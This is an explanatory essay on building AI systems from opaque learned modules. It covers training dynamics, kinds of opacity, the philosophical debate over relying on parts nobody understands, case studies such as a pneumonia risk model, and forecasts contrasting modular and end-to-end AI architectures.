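# Building AI systems from learned modules that nobody fully understands

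## What a learned module is and what nobody understands about it

A learned module is a part of a computer system that calculates with numbers found by training on examples. Engineers write only the form of the calculation, whereas in ordinary software a programmer writes every instruction. The numbers are called coefficients, weights or parameters. Speech recognisers, translation services and mail filters all contain learned modules. Their makers can print out every coefficient but have no good explanation of why a module gives the answers it does, or why training produced those coefficients.

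### A filter with two coefficients

Take a filter that sorts incoming messages into spam and wanted mail. It uses two counts: x₁, the number of words in the message that come from a list of sales words such as "free" and "winner", and x₂, the number of names that also appear in the user's address book. The filter multiplies each count by a coefficient and adds the results:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

It then turns z into a probability p between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). If p is above 0.5, the message goes to the spam folder. Statisticians call this method logistic regression. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, uses it to introduce text classification.

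Nobody chooses w₁ and w₂. Both start at zero, so at first p is 0.5 for every message. Training then goes through messages that people have already labelled (y = 1 for spam, y = 0 for wanted) and after each one adjusts both coefficients by the same rule:

new w = old w − η × (p − y) × x

Here η is the learning rate, a small step size such as 0.1. The product (p − y) × x is the slope, the rate at which the filter's error on this message would grow if the coefficient increased. The rule moves the coefficient in the direction opposite to the slope's sign.

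Suppose the first message is spam and contains three sales words and two familiar names. The filter gives 0.5 where the right answer is 1, so w₁ rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.15 and w₂ by 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.10. (Jurafsky and Martin work through this step with the same numbers for a film review, but they also train a constant term, which this filter leaves out.) The filter now wrongly counts a friend's name as a sign of spam. The second message is wanted and has four names and no sales words. Now z is 0.4 and p is 0.60, so w₂ falls by 0.1 × 0.60 × 4 = 0.24, to −0.14, while w₁ stays at 0.15. After two examples, both weights have sensible signs. A new message with two sales words and one name gets a p of 0.54, just enough to send it to the spam folder.

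If the same two messages had arrived in the opposite order, the coefficients would have been 0.18 and −0.08. In a model this small, the difference fades with more training, because the error has at most one lowest point and the rule leads there from any starting values. This is not guaranteed in networks with several layers.

### From two coefficients to a trillion

A neural network is, roughly, a stack of such filters. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and nobody decides what the values in between should stand for. The update rule is the same as before, except that the slope for each coefficient must be worked out backwards from the final error, layer by layer, with the chain rule of calculus. Engineers call this backpropagation. The method is no secret, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first machine-learning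 class often have to program it themselves.

MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a language model whose coefficients the Chinese company Xiaomi has released for anyone to download, has 1.02 trillion of them. Reading one coefficient a second would take about 32,000 years. Xiaomi trained the model on 27 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to the newsletter writer akmaier in *Xiaomi at the Trillion-Parameter Table*.

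In the 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, Andrej Karpathy described how learned modules change programmers' work. Programmers collect examples of the behaviour they want and write a rough skeleton of the calculation, and an automatic search finds the rest. When the result fails on some rare case, they add labelled examples of that case and train again, since there is no line of code to correct. Karpathy expected that in many applications people would have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate model they don't.

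Anyone who holds the coefficients of such a model knows every number in it and can repeat every multiplication and addition between input and output. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that a network is fully transparent in this mathematical sense, but adds that the resulting formula generally has no intelligible reading in terms of the thing it is about. In the mail filter, w₁ is how much one sales word counts towards spam. But a coefficient in the middle of a large network multiplies a value that is itself a blend of thousands of other values, and nobody has a name for the blend. An engineer can change that coefficient and calculate the effect on any one message, but this gives little idea of which kinds of message will now be misclassified. The full list of arithmetic steps doesn't explain the model, because an explanation has to be shorter than the calculation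 and carry over to other inputs.

### How modules join

In a phone app that translates speech, the speech recogniser is a **module**, a component with trained coefficients within a larger system. *Modular Deep Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, defines modules as autonomous computation functions and distinguishes them from the routing function, which controls what information reaches which module, and the aggregation function, which combines the modules' outputs.

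The **interface** is whatever passes between a module and the rest of the system. In the app, it is the written sentence that the recogniser sends to the translator. In other systems, it may be numbers with physical units or a network's internal vectors, which are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader.

**Composition** means joining modules, as when the recogniser's text goes into the translator and the translator's text goes into a speech synthesiser. The word also covers combining modules' coefficients rather than their outputs. For example, engineers might take two copies of a mail filter, one trained further on office mail and the other on private mail, and average their corresponding coefficients.

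Coefficients are **frozen** when engineers hold them fixed while training something else. If the app's makers add a small module to adapt the recogniser to a user's accent, and train only that module, the recogniser is frozen. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes the same arrangement inside a single network. The input passes through the early layers, then an inserted module, then the remaining layers, and training changes only the inserted module.

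**End-to-end training** is the opposite policy. The makers would train the recogniser, translator and synthesiser together, solely on the quality of the final spoken translation. They would usually first replace the text passed between the modules with vectors, because slopes do not pass easily through whole words. Karpathy counted this among the great advantages of learned software, since modules that were first trained separately can "meld into an optimal whole". But this training does not require the recogniser to produce a faithful transcript, so the recogniser no longer has a task of its own on which anyone could test it.

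**Black-box testing** judges a module only by its outputs on chosen inputs. In a **stand-alone test**, the app's makers play recorded sentences to the recogniser by itself. In an **in-system test**, they let two people hold a conversation through the whole app, so a garbled question can change the reply and therefore the speech the recogniser receives next.

### Three things an engineer may not know

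People who call a module a black box may mean that they cannot say what it will do on a new input, that they do not know how it gets from an input to its output (**prediction opacity**), or that they do not know how or why training arrived at its coefficients (**learning opacity**). Both terms come from Stein and Raidl's *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026). *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls a closely related pair inference opacity and training opacity. All three kinds of ignorance usually apply to a large language model, which makes them easy to confuse, but each can occur alone.

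Behaviour can be unknown although everything else is clear. Suppose ecologists fit a module with one coefficient to records of an insect population. It takes this year's population x, as a fraction of the maximum, and returns next year's as r × x × (1 − x). A one-line formula gives the r that fits the records best, say 4, so the fitting holds no mystery and neither does the calculation. Then the ecologists run the module ten years ahead. Stein and Raidl give the figures for this equation: a start of 0.51 ends at about 0.53, and a start of 0.52 ends at about 0.996. If the field count is good only to a percent or two, nobody can say which forecast the true population would have produced. (In practice the usual cause is duller, an input unlike any that the engineers tried.)

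Prediction opacity can also occur on its own. In one hypothetical case, a lender's module scores forms with twenty yes-or-no boxes. The module has 1,350 coefficients, one for every box, pair of boxes and triple, and each compares how often that combination appeared among repaid loans and among unrepaid ones. Anyone can recount the old forms and see where a coefficient came from. There are only 1,048,576 ways to fill in the form, so a computer can score them all and the lender knows every result in advance. But an applicant who asks why a form failed will get a sum of several hundred small terms, none of which decides the result by itself.

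Researchers trained a small network on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, and then worked out how it computed its answers. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) recounts that the network converted addition into rotation about a circle, using trigonometric identities that nobody had taught it and that its designers had not anticipated. The method is now written down, and the number of possible sums is finite, so researchers can check the network's behaviour on all of them. The network is still a real case of learning opacity, because knowing its method does not by itself explain why training produced rotation rather than another way of getting the same answers.

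### Why training is hard to explain

Most research on opacity concerns predictions. Stein and Raidl instead study training, which they treat as a dynamical system, a state that changes step by step under a fixed rule. The state is the full set of coefficients, the rule is the update formula, and the training data serve as the environment. They ask whether training shares three properties that make natural systems, such as the weather or an ecosystem, hard to understand.

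Training is sensitive to starting conditions. A network's coefficients start at small random values, which engineers draw from a probability distribution. The curve p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is nearly flat when z is far from zero, so the coefficients of a unit that starts there hardly move. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment from 2010 in which the starting distribution changed the test error by up to 12%, and one from 2015 in which a network trained properly under one distribution and not at all under another, although the two differed in a single parameter. Unlike a meteorologist, the researcher has the exact rule and the exact starting state, but lacks what Stein and Raidl call pragmatic understanding, the ability to foresee roughly what a choice will do without running the whole calculation.

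In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how changing individual coefficients affects training. They made two copies of a small image-recognition network, altered one slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order, with every source of randomness fixed. At the start of training, changing a single coefficient was enough to send the copies to different solutions. To measure how different the solutions were, they moved in a straight line from one finished set of coefficients to the other and recorded how much the error rose along the way. The same small changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training, and the distance between the copies did not show the exponential growth expected in textbook chaos. In these networks, then, most of the sensitivity is at the very start of training. Since the copies end up with similar accuracy,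 this sensitivity matters less for a module's test score than for its internal workings and for whether it can be averaged with another module.

The next obstacle is feedback, which already occurs in the mail filter. After the first message, w₂ was 0.10, which raised p on the second message from 0.50 to 0.60 and so made the correction to w₂ larger. In a network, every correction depends on the current values of the other coefficients and alters the corrections that follow. Because of such loops, natural systems often have no formula that gives a later state without stepping through all the earlier ones. Stein and Raidl cautiously suggest that feedback loops may also be why nobody has a workable theory of how individual coefficients change in networks of realistic size. Researchers therefore generalise from experiments, a method with several weaknesses: set-ups that favour the hoped-for result,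 loosely defined concepts, and statistical tests whose assumptions seldom hold. Some published findings about networks have failed to replicate.

Training also depends on its context, meaning the data and their order. Some dependence is necessary, since a procedure unaffected by its data could not learn from them, but differences too small to notice can also affect the result. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, a change to a single training image, too slight for the eye to see, reversed the network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. In biology, dependence on context also means that an explanation that holds in one environment often fails in another. Stein and Raidl leave open whether the same is true of explanations of training, as they know of no study that has checked.

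Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because a procedure without these properties would no longer learn the way networks do. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, start from much the same facts but are far more hopeful. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," they write. They see complexity as the obstacle, and physics has handled complexity before by predicting averages instead of the behavior of single particles. Deep learning already has some results of this kind. Under one way of scaling a network's settings, the best learning rate for a narrow network stays close to the best for a much wider one, so engineers can save compute by tuning the narrow network and using the same value for the wide one. Stein and Raidl find this kind of prediction lacking, so the result makes their examples from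 2010 and 2015 look somewhat dated.

The two positions are closer than their conclusions suggest. Stein and Raidl themselves call coarser description a promising route, and Simon and colleagues concede that engineers still find most training methods by trial and error. But a theory of averages leaves much unexplained for someone who assembles systems from parts. It may accurately predict the error of a whole family of models without explaining why one module misreads a certain kind of message when a module trained the same way in a separate run does not.

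This raises two practical questions. Can modules trained separately, perhaps by different companies on different data, still work when one feeds another or when someone merges their coefficients? And can an engineer rely on the result without knowing what the coefficients do or how training arrived at them? Researchers can now interpret some of what happens inside a trained network. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that independent checks can establish reliability even when nobody understands how the network works inside, though other philosophers disagree.

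## Whether an engineer must understand a part to rely on it

In the 2020 essay *Search versus design*, the AI safety researcher Alex Flint argued that people cannot trust a complicated machine unless they understand how its parts work. If he is right, a system made of learned modules could perform well for years without giving anyone good grounds for relying on it. Some philosophers of computing hold nearly the opposite view, that if a process gives right answers most of the time, that is reason enough to believe the next one. Both sides have good examples, which differ mainly in how well anyone can predict the part's inputs.

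### Flint's argument

Flint starts with how engineers rely on one another's work. A programmer who keeps customer records in Postgres, a common database program, has usually never read its code, but knows that one command adds a row to a table and another fetches it back. Flint calls this a helpful story, meaning a simple and accurate account of a part. The account is accurate if someone can treat the part as though it were that simple without coming to harm.

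An account of how a part works can be false, so engineers need a way to check it. An engineer who doubts the account of a car's engine can look at the pistons, valves and pump, each of which has its own short account, and check whether they would together do the engine's job. Each level adds only a little "glue" between the parts to understand, so nobody has to hold the entire car in mind. Flint points out that US regulators approve a new aircraft based on both test flights and the manufacturer's description of each subsystem.

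Flint argues that training does not produce parts like these. Programmers regularly stop to split their code into functions with one-line descriptions, because they would otherwise lose track of it. A training procedure moves the coefficients in whatever direction lowers the error, whether or not a person could understand the result. Flint thinks only a tiny fraction of the coefficient sets that would do a task well can be divided into pieces with simple descriptions, and nothing steers training towards them. Engineers are left with black-box testing, which Flint accepts for simple artifacts but not for an aircraft, a self-driving car or an advanced AI system.

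The essay's main example is a network that sorts whole numbers from smallest to largest. This task is well suited to training because everyone agrees on what a sorted list is, a computer can generate as many examples as needed, and the kinds of input are known in advance. Even if the network passed every test, Flint would refuse to use it where one wrong list could kill people, because the tests only covered lists up to some length and numbers up to some size, and nothing justifies assuming that the network sorts correctly beyond those limits.

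Insertion sort, an ordinary sorting method, takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its proper place among those already in order. If the first k numbers are in order before a step, the first k + 1 are in order after it, so an engineer knows without testing that the method works for a list of any length. To get the same assurance about the network, Flint would trace numbers through its layers, write fragments of pseudocode for what each group of coefficients seems to do, and then try to prove that the fragments together form a sorting method.

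The example is good evidence that understanding a network can justify relying on it for inputs nobody has tried, but weaker evidence that nothing else can. Engineers could run every output through a few lines of ordinary code, which check that no number is smaller than the one before it and that the list contains the same numbers as the input. If an output fails the check, an ordinary sorting method is used instead. This prevents the system from returning a wrong list, without anyone having to understand the network. It works because a short program can check whether an answer is correct. No such program exists for another of Flint's examples, a network that tells pictures of cats from pictures of dogs.

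Flint grants that the cat-and-dog network has a helpful story: put in a picture and get back a label with a probability. Programmers can build the network into a larger system on that basis. But they cannot check the story by looking one level down, because the network has no parts that, like an engine's pistons and valves, have helpful stories of their own. So the dispute is about whether any evidence other than a look at the next level down can show that the story is accurate.

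Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that tests cannot show that a large network will work on untested inputs. Worden imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin and gets 120 test problems right. If a normal calculator passed the same tests, they would support a theory of how it works, and that theory would cover every other pair of numbers. No theory of the table is shorter than the table itself, so Worden counts each passed test as evidence only about the entry it checked.

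This claim is too strong. If the engineer draws the 120 problems at random from those that users will actually enter, 120 right answers are good evidence that most of the other answers users get will be right too, however the table was made. Opinion polls rely on the same reasoning. But the tests cannot show that every entry is right, or which entries are wrong. Worden also thinks a tractable theory of a large network is impossible in principle. Researchers did find such a theory for the clock-arithmetic network that Park describes, but that network is tiny.

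### Being right most of the time

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma defend reliance on opaque programs in medicine. They imagine dose-AI, a program that calculates chemotherapy doses by a method nobody can follow. In their view, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because a reliable program produced it. This position is called computational reliabilism, and Durán and Nico Formanek first worked it out for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). It comes from a general theory of knowledge that says a belief is justified if it comes from a process that yields mostly true beliefs, which is why people were right to trust their eyesight before anyone knew what a retina does.

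One success does not show that a process is reliable. Durán and Formanek give the example of a coffee machine. A good espresso today is a sign of good espresso tomorrow if the machine consistently tends to make it, but not if the machine is broken and the cup was lucky. Durán and Jongsma rely on four kinds of evidence to distinguish a reliable program from a lucky one without looking inside. Developers compare the program's results with known solutions and experimental data. They check whether the results depend on some artefact of the model. They look at how earlier programs and methods of the same kind have performed. Experts, in this case oncologists, also judge the output. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) add that other kinds of evidence could be included, and that the degree of trust depends on the evidence behind it.

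Durán and Jongsma also argue that if engineers write a second program to explain a black box, for example by highlighting the parts of a skin photograph that led to a diagnosis of cancer, they then need a reason to believe the second program. It may leave out something important, and its own workings may be just as hard to follow. This is a fair point against explanations that engineers add afterwards, and Flint has a similar complaint about a medical network whose makers trained it to resemble a decision tree. The tree and the network agreed on only about 85–90% of the test cases, so the tree could not help explain the rest. But the point does not apply to parts that engineers build to be understandable from the start, which is what Flint wants. Durán and Jongsma are also not entirely consistent, since they treat transparency as unnecessary in one place and as "necessary, although not sufficient"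 in another, as Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) noticed in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*.

### Over which inputs?

"Right most of the time" means little unless the inputs are specified. Suppose the makers of the speech-translation app test its recogniser on 1,000 recordings, 900 from quiet rooms and 100 from the street. It gets 891 of the quiet recordings and 59 of the street recordings right, so its accuracy is 95% overall but only 59% for a user at a bus stop. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) includes this condition in its definition, which equates the chance of a true belief with accuracy over "the relevant set of situations". Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) similarly refers to "an appropriate range of cases". Neither phrase specifies which cases count. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* points out that when a doctor and a program disagree,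 either may come out as more reliable, depending on the level of comparison.

*Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (Buijsman, 2023) gives an example of how much a module's reliability depends on the range of inputs considered. An image classifier recognised school buses, fire trucks and motor scooters perfectly in their usual positions, but when experimenters rotated the vehicles, it misclassified 97% of the possible poses and mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Virtually every learned module is unreliable over all possible inputs, which include pictures of pure static, yet classifiers of this kind do rather well in self-driving cars on highways. Reliability can also change over time. Programs that forecast demand for shops were accurate until the covid-19 pandemic, when customers suddenly bought hand gel and face masks. The forecasts then failed, although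 the programs had not changed.

Buijsman's answer is to measure reliability afresh for each result, over cases that resemble it. The inputs must be close to the actual input by some measure such as

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / mₖ

Here xₖ and x′ₖ are the values of the k-th variable in the two inputs, and mₖ is the typical spread of that variable. On loan forms, dividing by the spread keeps a thousand-euro difference in income from outweighing a ten-year difference in age. The results must also be similar. If the classifier reports a hammer, the engineer should look at pictures where it reports a hammer or should have, because such models are good at recognizing hammers and teapots but bad at recognizing screens and printers.

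This is better than a single overall score, but it requires data close to each input, which engineers lack for unusual inputs. Joining modules makes this problem worse. A translator tested on typed sentences may receive unpunctuated text from a speech recogniser. A new version of the recogniser can then change the translator's inputs again, even if nobody changes the translator.

Doboszewski and Elder describe a failure of this kind from cosmology. Researchers trained a model on galaxies from one set of simulated universes, and it could estimate the density of matter in a whole universe from a single galaxy, to within about 10%. It could not do this for galaxies from a different set of simulations, and because the network was opaque, nobody could easily tell why. Doboszewski and Elder therefore accept opaque methods only if the training data cover a wide range of physical possibilities and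 researchers keep track of possible biases and test the method in areas that other methods have already explored. Outside those areas, they say researchers should believe its results only where independent methods agree.

A search for asteroids in Hubble telescope images meets most of these conditions. Volunteers marked 1,488 trails, and a network trained on their work found 2,487 more in the archive. Astronomers checked these and confirmed 1,701. About a third remained unconfirmed, which did little damage because the astronomers never meant to rely on the network alone.

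The philosopher Paul Humphreys objects that counting right answers is not enough, because a single grave error can destroy trust in a program while barely changing its average accuracy. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that trust should depend on conditions. A face recogniser that works on uncovered faces is still reliable for those. When people start to wear masks, its users should suspend their trust until the masks come off or someone improves the program. Durán would also excuse an error as bad luck if it does not recur when users run the program again under similar conditions. This second defence is of little use for learned modules, because a frozen network with no random element repeats the same error on the same input.

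One of Durán's examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after its launch in 1996. Its guidance software contained a module from the older Ariane 4 that converted the horizontal velocity to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The Ariane 5 flew differently, and the value went over that limit. Programmers had written the module line by line, so nothing about it was opaque, and it had worked on the Ariane 4. But nobody had adequately checked whether it could handle the values that the Ariane 5's flight would produce.

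It can be hard even to list the conditions under which a learned module works. Aaron Bornstein recounts in Nautilus how Adrian Thompson of Sussex University used software in 1996 to find a circuit that could tell two audio tones apart. After thousands of rounds of rearranging components, the software found one that worked almost perfectly. It used fewer components than an engineer would have, and some of those it needed were not connected to the rest. Thompson eventually found that the circuit depended on faint electromagnetic interference between neighbouring components. It failed when he copied the layout to other components, or even when the room temperature changed. An engineer who had seen only the test results would probably not have thought to list temperature among the conditions of use.

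### Propellers, drag and aspirin

Engineers have often relied on numbers that no theory could supply. Between 1916 and 1926 William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University measured the performance of model propellers in a wind tunnel, a story that Walter Vincenti tells in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). Theory could not yet predict a propeller's performance well enough for aircraft designers. So Durand and Lesley made models that differed step by step in features such as pitch and blade width, and measured each over a range of working conditions. They expressed results such as the thrust T as coefficients, in modern notation

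C = T / (ρn²D⁴)

where ρ is the density of the air, n the number of turns per second and D the propeller's diameter. For a given shape, C depends almost entirely on one quantity, V/(nD), the distance the aircraft advances in one turn divided by the diameter. A designer could take the curve for a small model and apply it to a full-sized propeller without being able to derive a single value on it.

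Like the numbers in a learned module, the designers' coefficients came from data, and people used them without an explanation. But the designers knew from physics which few quantities mattered and what rule to use for scaling up. With so few inputs, they could measure across the whole range in use, and the curve was smooth enough to read off values between the measured points.

Even the drag on a ball can change abruptly with speed. A ball's air resistance is ½ρv²AC, where ρ is the density of the air, v the ball's speed, A its cross-section and C a measured drag coefficient. For a smooth ball, C stays between about 0.4 and 0.5 over a wide range of speeds, then falls to less than half of that. Around 1912, Gustave Eiffel's laboratory in Paris and Ludwig Prandtl's in Göttingen obtained very different values for spheres because they had measured on opposite sides of the drop. But at ordinary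 speeds, the coefficient of a smooth ball depends mainly on a single number that combines speed, size and the properties of the air, so anyone who measures at closely spaced values of that number will find the drop.

A grey photograph of 100 by 100 pixels gives an image classifier 10,000 inputs. That is far too many to measure on a grid, and nobody knows of one or two combinations of them that determine whether the photograph shows a dog. The classifier's response isn't smooth either. In some cases that Buijsman cites, changing a single pixel changed the label dramatically. The precedent applies much better to small modules. If a network estimates thrust from pitch and V/(nD), engineers can plot its entire output as a surface and look for bumps, so it hardly matters that they can't interpret its coefficients.

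Medicines are a closer match for large modules, since the human body has too many variables for any grid. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. They relied on experience with patients and, increasingly, on controlled trials. Véliz and colleagues partly accept the parallel, but object that aspirin's mechanism is constant while many algorithms change as they take in new information. Freezing a module's coefficients removes this difference.

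It does not remove another difficulty they raise. Suppose a program has correctly learned that patients from a district with a toxic factory tend to have severe cancers. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the program still rates cancers from that district as severe. Surgeons therefore remove tumours that would never have done harm, and each operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment, and a trial from before the closure would be out of date.

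### Too much content to read

Flint may be asking for something that no capable system could offer. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes an argument like this, using the fact that tyres are usually black as an example. If programmers write such facts into an AI system by hand, they will need an enormous number of them, with exceptions (a muddy tyre does not look black), and the code will be too long for anyone to understand. Cyc, a project that set out in the 1980s to write down common sense as logical rules, is the standard cautionary example. If programmers do not write the facts in, the system has to learn them, and the learned content will be just as extensive. The learning algorithm may be short and clear, but this is already true of language models, and nobody fully understands what they have learned.

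Converting a large model to a different format would not make it easier to understand. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion coefficients, and a diagram of causes and effects with 175 billion unlabelled arrows would be no easier to read. Drastically cutting the number of coefficients would not help either. An average adult knows about 20,000 words, so a system with 175,000 coefficients would have fewer than nine per word to hold everything a person knows about the things those words stand for.

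Byrnes is convincing about the amount of content, but engineers may still be able to guarantee some things about a system whose content they have not read. One reply draws on computer security, where people have much more success making complex things safe by restricting how they build them than by trying to prove an arbitrary object safe afterwards. For example, a loop that runs exactly a hundred times will stop. Another loop takes a positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. As of 2025, mathematicians had not proved that this loop stops for every starting number, though computers had confirmed it up to 2⁷¹. A programmer who needs a guarantee for all numbers avoids writing such loops.

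The same approach can work for learned modules. In the mail filter, w₂ rose to 0.10 after one message, so the filter briefly counted familiar names as a sign of spam. If its makers had reset w₂ to zero whenever it became positive, no training data could have caused that fault. Similarly, in a network with several layers, if every coefficient that multiplies a value is zero or positive and every unit's output rises with its input, then raising an input can never lower the final output. This is true however many coefficients there are, and nobody has to read them to rely on it.

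A network restricted this way can represent only rising relationships, and engineers must know beforehand which guarantee they want. Nobody knows how to write "does no harm" as a restriction on the coefficients of a language model. Some researchers had hoped for designs that separate a system's knowledge from its method of making decisions, so that people could examine only the method. But language models mix the two in the same coefficients.

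### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Doctors could then treat low-risk patients at home and keep hospital beds for the others. Caruana (2017) reports that neural networks were the most accurate of the several methods the researchers tried. Course slides by Verma and Gill (2021) give a score of 0.86 for the networks and 0.77 for logistic regression. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so random guessing would score 0.5.

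Another method produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Asthmatic patients often sought help sooner, and the hospital sent them to intensive care, so fewer of them died. If doctors had used the prediction to send these patients home, they would have withdrawn the care that lowered their risk. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They chose logistic regression instead because they could see and correct its coefficient for asthma.

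More testing on the hospital's records would not have exposed the problem, because further records would have contained the same intensively treated asthmatics, and a model that rated them as low-risk would have scored well. Buijsman's local measure would not have revealed it either, because the model was right about similar patients too. Durán and Jongsma's account can explain the case, since it separates believing a result from acting on it. A doctor could have been justified in believing that an asthmatic patient would probably survive, and still have been badly wrong to send the patient home.

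The networks' lead in accuracy did not last. In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, presented a model that restricts the form of the calculation. It gives each item in the patient's record its own curve, with some extra terms for pairs of items, and adds up the results:

risk score = f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Doctors can look at every curve and change any they know to be misleading. According to Caruana's abstract for a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a model of this type was as accurate on the pneumonia data as the best of the old networks. The effect of asthma was visible in the model.

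Nobody worked out what the neural networks' coefficients meant. A readable model trained on the same records exposed the fault, with the help of doctors who knew enough to find one of its rules alarming. Engineers can use this method wherever each input has its own meaning, as the items in a patient's record do. It would not work for an X-ray image, because a doctor could not interpret a separate curve for each pixel.

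## Forecasts of AI made of parts and of AI trained as one piece

Engineers can test, restrict or replace a module only if the system has modules with separate jobs. Researchers have disagreed for about a decade over whether advanced AI will have such modules. Some expected it to consist of many specialised parts with clear boundaries. Others thought that one network, trained all at once, would outperform any system people could assemble from parts.

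### A library of routines

In *The future of deep learning* (2017), François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software for building neural networks, predicted that AI models would become more like ordinary programs. They would combine neural networks, for intuition and pattern recognition, with formal algorithms, for reasoning, search and memory. Both kinds of routine would be stored in a global library. When a system developed similar routines for several tasks, it would add one general version to the library, much as programmers publish packages for reuse. It could then assemble routines from the library into a program for a new task, using very little data.

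Chollet's early example of such a mixture was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. One network gives each possible move a probability, and another estimates who is winning. A search procedure that programmers wrote by hand decides which moves to explore further. Roughly, it keeps picking the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result of the continuations explored so far, and P is the probability the first network gives the move. N is the number of times the search has passed through the current position, n is the number of times it has tried this move there, and c is a constant. A high P makes the search try a move early. But each try increases n and shrinks the second term, so if the results are poor, the search turns to other moves. This limits the damage from a bad suggestion, even though nobody can interpret the network that made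 it.

Later in 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which merged the two networks into one and kept the search.

### A system of services

Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute made a broader forecast in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to be a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a book. Writers on AI risk had usually pictured a single agent pursuing its own goals. In Drexler's forecast, some services would develop new ones, so the collection could learn to do almost anything people wanted, even if no single part could.

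Drexler argued that engineers get the best results by training each skill in depth and using it in many places. A driving system trained only on roads may never learn that children run after balls, because this rarely happens there. A separate model of human behaviour could learn it from playgrounds, where it is common, and engineers could then use that model in cars and other products.

Drexler's forecast did not require anyone to understand the parts. He expected deep-learning methods to remain opaque, but thought engineers could still control a system by controlling what each part receives. A translation service that has never had access to a customer's bank details cannot reveal them, whatever its coefficients are. This guarantee depends on engineers being able to tell what information crosses each interface.

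### A model of the world and a search

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, also wants separate parts but expects all the important ones to be learned. His 2022 design had six parts, which *ARYA* (2026) lists: a configurator that sets objectives, a perception module, a world model that predicts future states, a cost module that evaluates them, an actor that proposes actions, and a short-term memory. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika, he concentrates on the world model and the search that uses it.

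Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup. The perception module turns the camera picture into a vector s. The world model f takes this vector and a possible movement a, and predicts the vector that would follow:

s(t + 1) = f(s(t), a(t))

The search tries sequences of movements in this way and picks the one with the lowest total cost, where the cost measures how far each predicted state is from the goal. Engineers could give the robot a different goal by changing the cost, without retraining the world model. LeCun contrasts this with a pure language model, which produces one word after another without searching for the best answer.

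LeCun trains the perception module and the predictor together so that the vectors keep what is predictable in a video and omit the rest, since nobody can predict every pixel. One known failure is that the perception module gives the same output for every picture, which makes the output easy to predict but useless because it contains no information about the picture. The system has separate parts, but people can't read the vectors passed between them because the vectors' meaning comes from the joint training.

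A proof from May 2026 gives conditions under which such vectors correspond to real quantities. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero proved that one training method recovers the true variables behind the pictures, up to a rotation, if those variables follow a bell-shaped distribution and the data cover the possible states evenly. They tested this on a simulated arm with two joints. With evenly spread positions, the vectors accounted for about 95% of the variation in the joint angles. With data from an arm pursuing a goal, which is the kind of data working robots produce, they never accounted for more than 50%.

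LeCun has since argued for dividing learning itself into parts as well. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) propose one system that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a controller that switches between them. They point out that human experts currently do the switching by deciding which data will train which component.

### The case for training everything together

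Machine learning has tended to move towards systems with fewer boundaries between their parts. *Software 2.0*, Karpathy's essay on learned software, describes how image recognition used to rely on visual features that people designed, with a little learning at the end, until learned features proved much better. Speech recognition changed in the same way. Karpathy compared training separately built networks further together to having a web browser that could redesign the low-level instructions ten layers beneath it to run faster.

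Richard Ngo discussed the services model with Drexler before publication. The main objection in Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) is that many tasks do not divide neatly. For example, writing the post required Ngo to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and keep revising it. It is hard to say what an "understanding" service would hand over to an "essay-writing" service. Ngo claimed that modules with roles and interfaces that people specify, or even understand, would lose to ones that emerge from training, not that advanced AI would have no modules.

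Ngo also doubted that a system built from safe services would itself be safe. A person or another service has to combine the services for each new task. A service that did this well would need broad knowledge and long-term plans, and would start to resemble the general agent that Drexler hoped to avoid.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, reached a similar view in a widely read summary of Drexler's report. He expected structured systems to come first, because they need less computing power, and integrated ones to replace them task by task as data and computing power grew.

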